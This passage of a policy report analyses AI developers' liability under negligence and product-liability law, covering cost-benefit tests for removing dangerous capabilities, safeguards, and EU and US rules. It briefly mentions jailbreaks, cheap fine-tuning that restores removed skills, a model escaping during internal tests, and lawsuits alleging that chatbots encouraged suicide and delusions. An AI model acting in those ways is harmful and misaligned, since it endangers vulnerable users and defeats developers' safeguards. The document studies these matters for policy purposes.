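A developer can also combine precautions, and whether Hand's formula requires a particular one then depends on which others are already in place. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of $2 billion, and removing the capability would by itself cut the chance of attack from 10% to 1%. Removal would save $180 million in expected losses and cost $150 million, so the developer should do it. But if good classifiers had already lowered the chance to 2%, and removal would again prevent nine-tenths of the remaining attacks, the chance would fall to 0.2% and removal would save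 only $36 million. A developer with good safeguards may therefore be free to leave in a skill that a careless developer would have to remove.

With a loss of $20 billion, adding removal to the classifiers would save $360 million, and the developer should do both.

If the developer publishes the weights, the model no longer has classifiers or lasting refusals, and the chance of attack returns to about 10%. Removing the skill is then worth the $150 million it costs, even if an attack would cause a loss of only $2 billion, provided the removal lasts. If someone can restore the skill for $100 and post the result online, the developer gets very little for its money.

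### What could defeat a lawsuit

A victim would have trouble winning such a case even if the figures supported the claim. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A patient injured because ransomware shut down a hospital would probably have a better claim than a company that only lost money, though the harm from most cyberattacks is financial. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should widen the duty of care where a model itself behaves like a human wrongdoer, for example by defrauding a customer.

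The developer could also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only when the attacker used a sophisticated jailbreak, since a company shouldn't be able to build weak safeguards and then blame the person who got past them. American courts often reject the defence when the crime was what the missing precaution should have prevented.

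Several parties may share the fault. Suppose a classifier misses an attack, a software maintainer has ignored a report of the flaw, and a hospital hasn't installed its updates for months. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeing such harm in general terms can establish that a developer had a duty of care, but doesn't settle how to divide the fault. The paper proposes using the log of exchanges between user and model as the main evidence. This could work for a model on the company's servers, but someone running downloaded weights can delete the log.

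Liability can also punish developers for testing their models, because every dangerous capability that they measure and publish is evidence that they foresaw the harm. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can therefore discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing them. *Operational Agency* suggests treating a lack of testing as negligence. This would help, but a court would first have to know which tests a careful company would have run. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments urgently need to regulate development in advance, with public bodies or neutral experts checking that companies investigate the risks properly.

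### Whether a filtered model is a reasonable alternative design

Victims of a dangerous product can sometimes sue under product liability instead. Under a common test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The chemist's filtered solvent would be a good example of such an alternative. A victim of an AI-assisted attack might likewise argue that the developer should have sold a filtered model.

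Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot's maker over her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim in the case to proceed. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Other families have sued OpenAI over suicides, and one suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusions about his mother before he killed her. None of the suits Ramakrishnan lists is about a cyberattack or a weapon.

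Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have proposed safer designs that include firm refusals to discuss self-harm, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. They have not needed to ask developers to remove a capability. A developer whose model already has strong refusals and classifiers could therefore argue that it had adopted the reasonable alternative. The victim would then have to show that filtering out the capability would have prevented the attack at an acceptable cost when those safeguards didn't.

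For exploits, Claude Opus 5 may be the best candidate for an alternative design. It had no deliberate cyber training, but it programs very well and is already on sale, so a developer could hardly call such a model impractical. But if an attacker broke in through reused passwords, Opus 5 could probably have helped just as much, and the alternative design would have made no difference. The argument would be stronger if the attack had depended on a complete browser exploit.

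In a virology case, a victim could point to O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data and kept their other abilities. A developer would answer that those models were small and that nobody has shown the same result in a frontier model. That answer is reasonable for now, but it would fail once a company released a strong model trained on filtered data.

Ramakrishnan notes that product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. It wouldn't cover a model that escapes during internal tests, stolen weights, or many free releases of open weights, though negligence could cover all of these. A proposal published in Lawfare would combine product liability with a strict safety review before release, as the United States does for drugs and medical devices.

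### What the rules require

Existing rules mostly require developers to assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risk, and leave the choice of method to them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Because the list includes manipulation, they can't ignore persuasion, even if they no longer track it in their own frameworks.

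The Code's examples of mitigations cover all the responses except acceptance. They include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages or only to vetted users. Developers don't have to use all of these, but their mitigations must be appropriate and robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, given how they release the model. Refusal training would probably not meet that standard once anyone can fine-tune the model, so developers could in effect be required to remove a skill before publishing the weights, or else not publish them.

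California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't prescribe particular mitigations. The legislature's findings mention "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which is close to the language of negligence. New York has passed a similar law. Another California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

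The companies' own frameworks set thresholds and require safeguards for models that reach them. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic isn't certain that Opus 5 has reached CB-1 but treats it as if it had. It therefore applies safeguards that leave the skill in the model: real-time classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the weights.

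OpenAI's framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI listed monitoring, alignment and security measures, but did not list removing the model's cyber capabilities.

Campaigners for stricter rules don't necessarily demand removal either. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would classify frontier models as products. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider its controls, its safeguards against misuse and its testing before release, including whether the developer had looked for emergent capabilities. Following regulations or industry practice would not be enough to defeat a claim.

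The bill would be hardest on companies that publish weights. A developer could normally avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But this defence would not cover alterations that the developer knew, or should have known, its release would make possible. If a company removed a skill from a model before publishing it, and someone restored the skill with a cheap, well-known fine-tuning method, the company could still be liable for the attack that followed.
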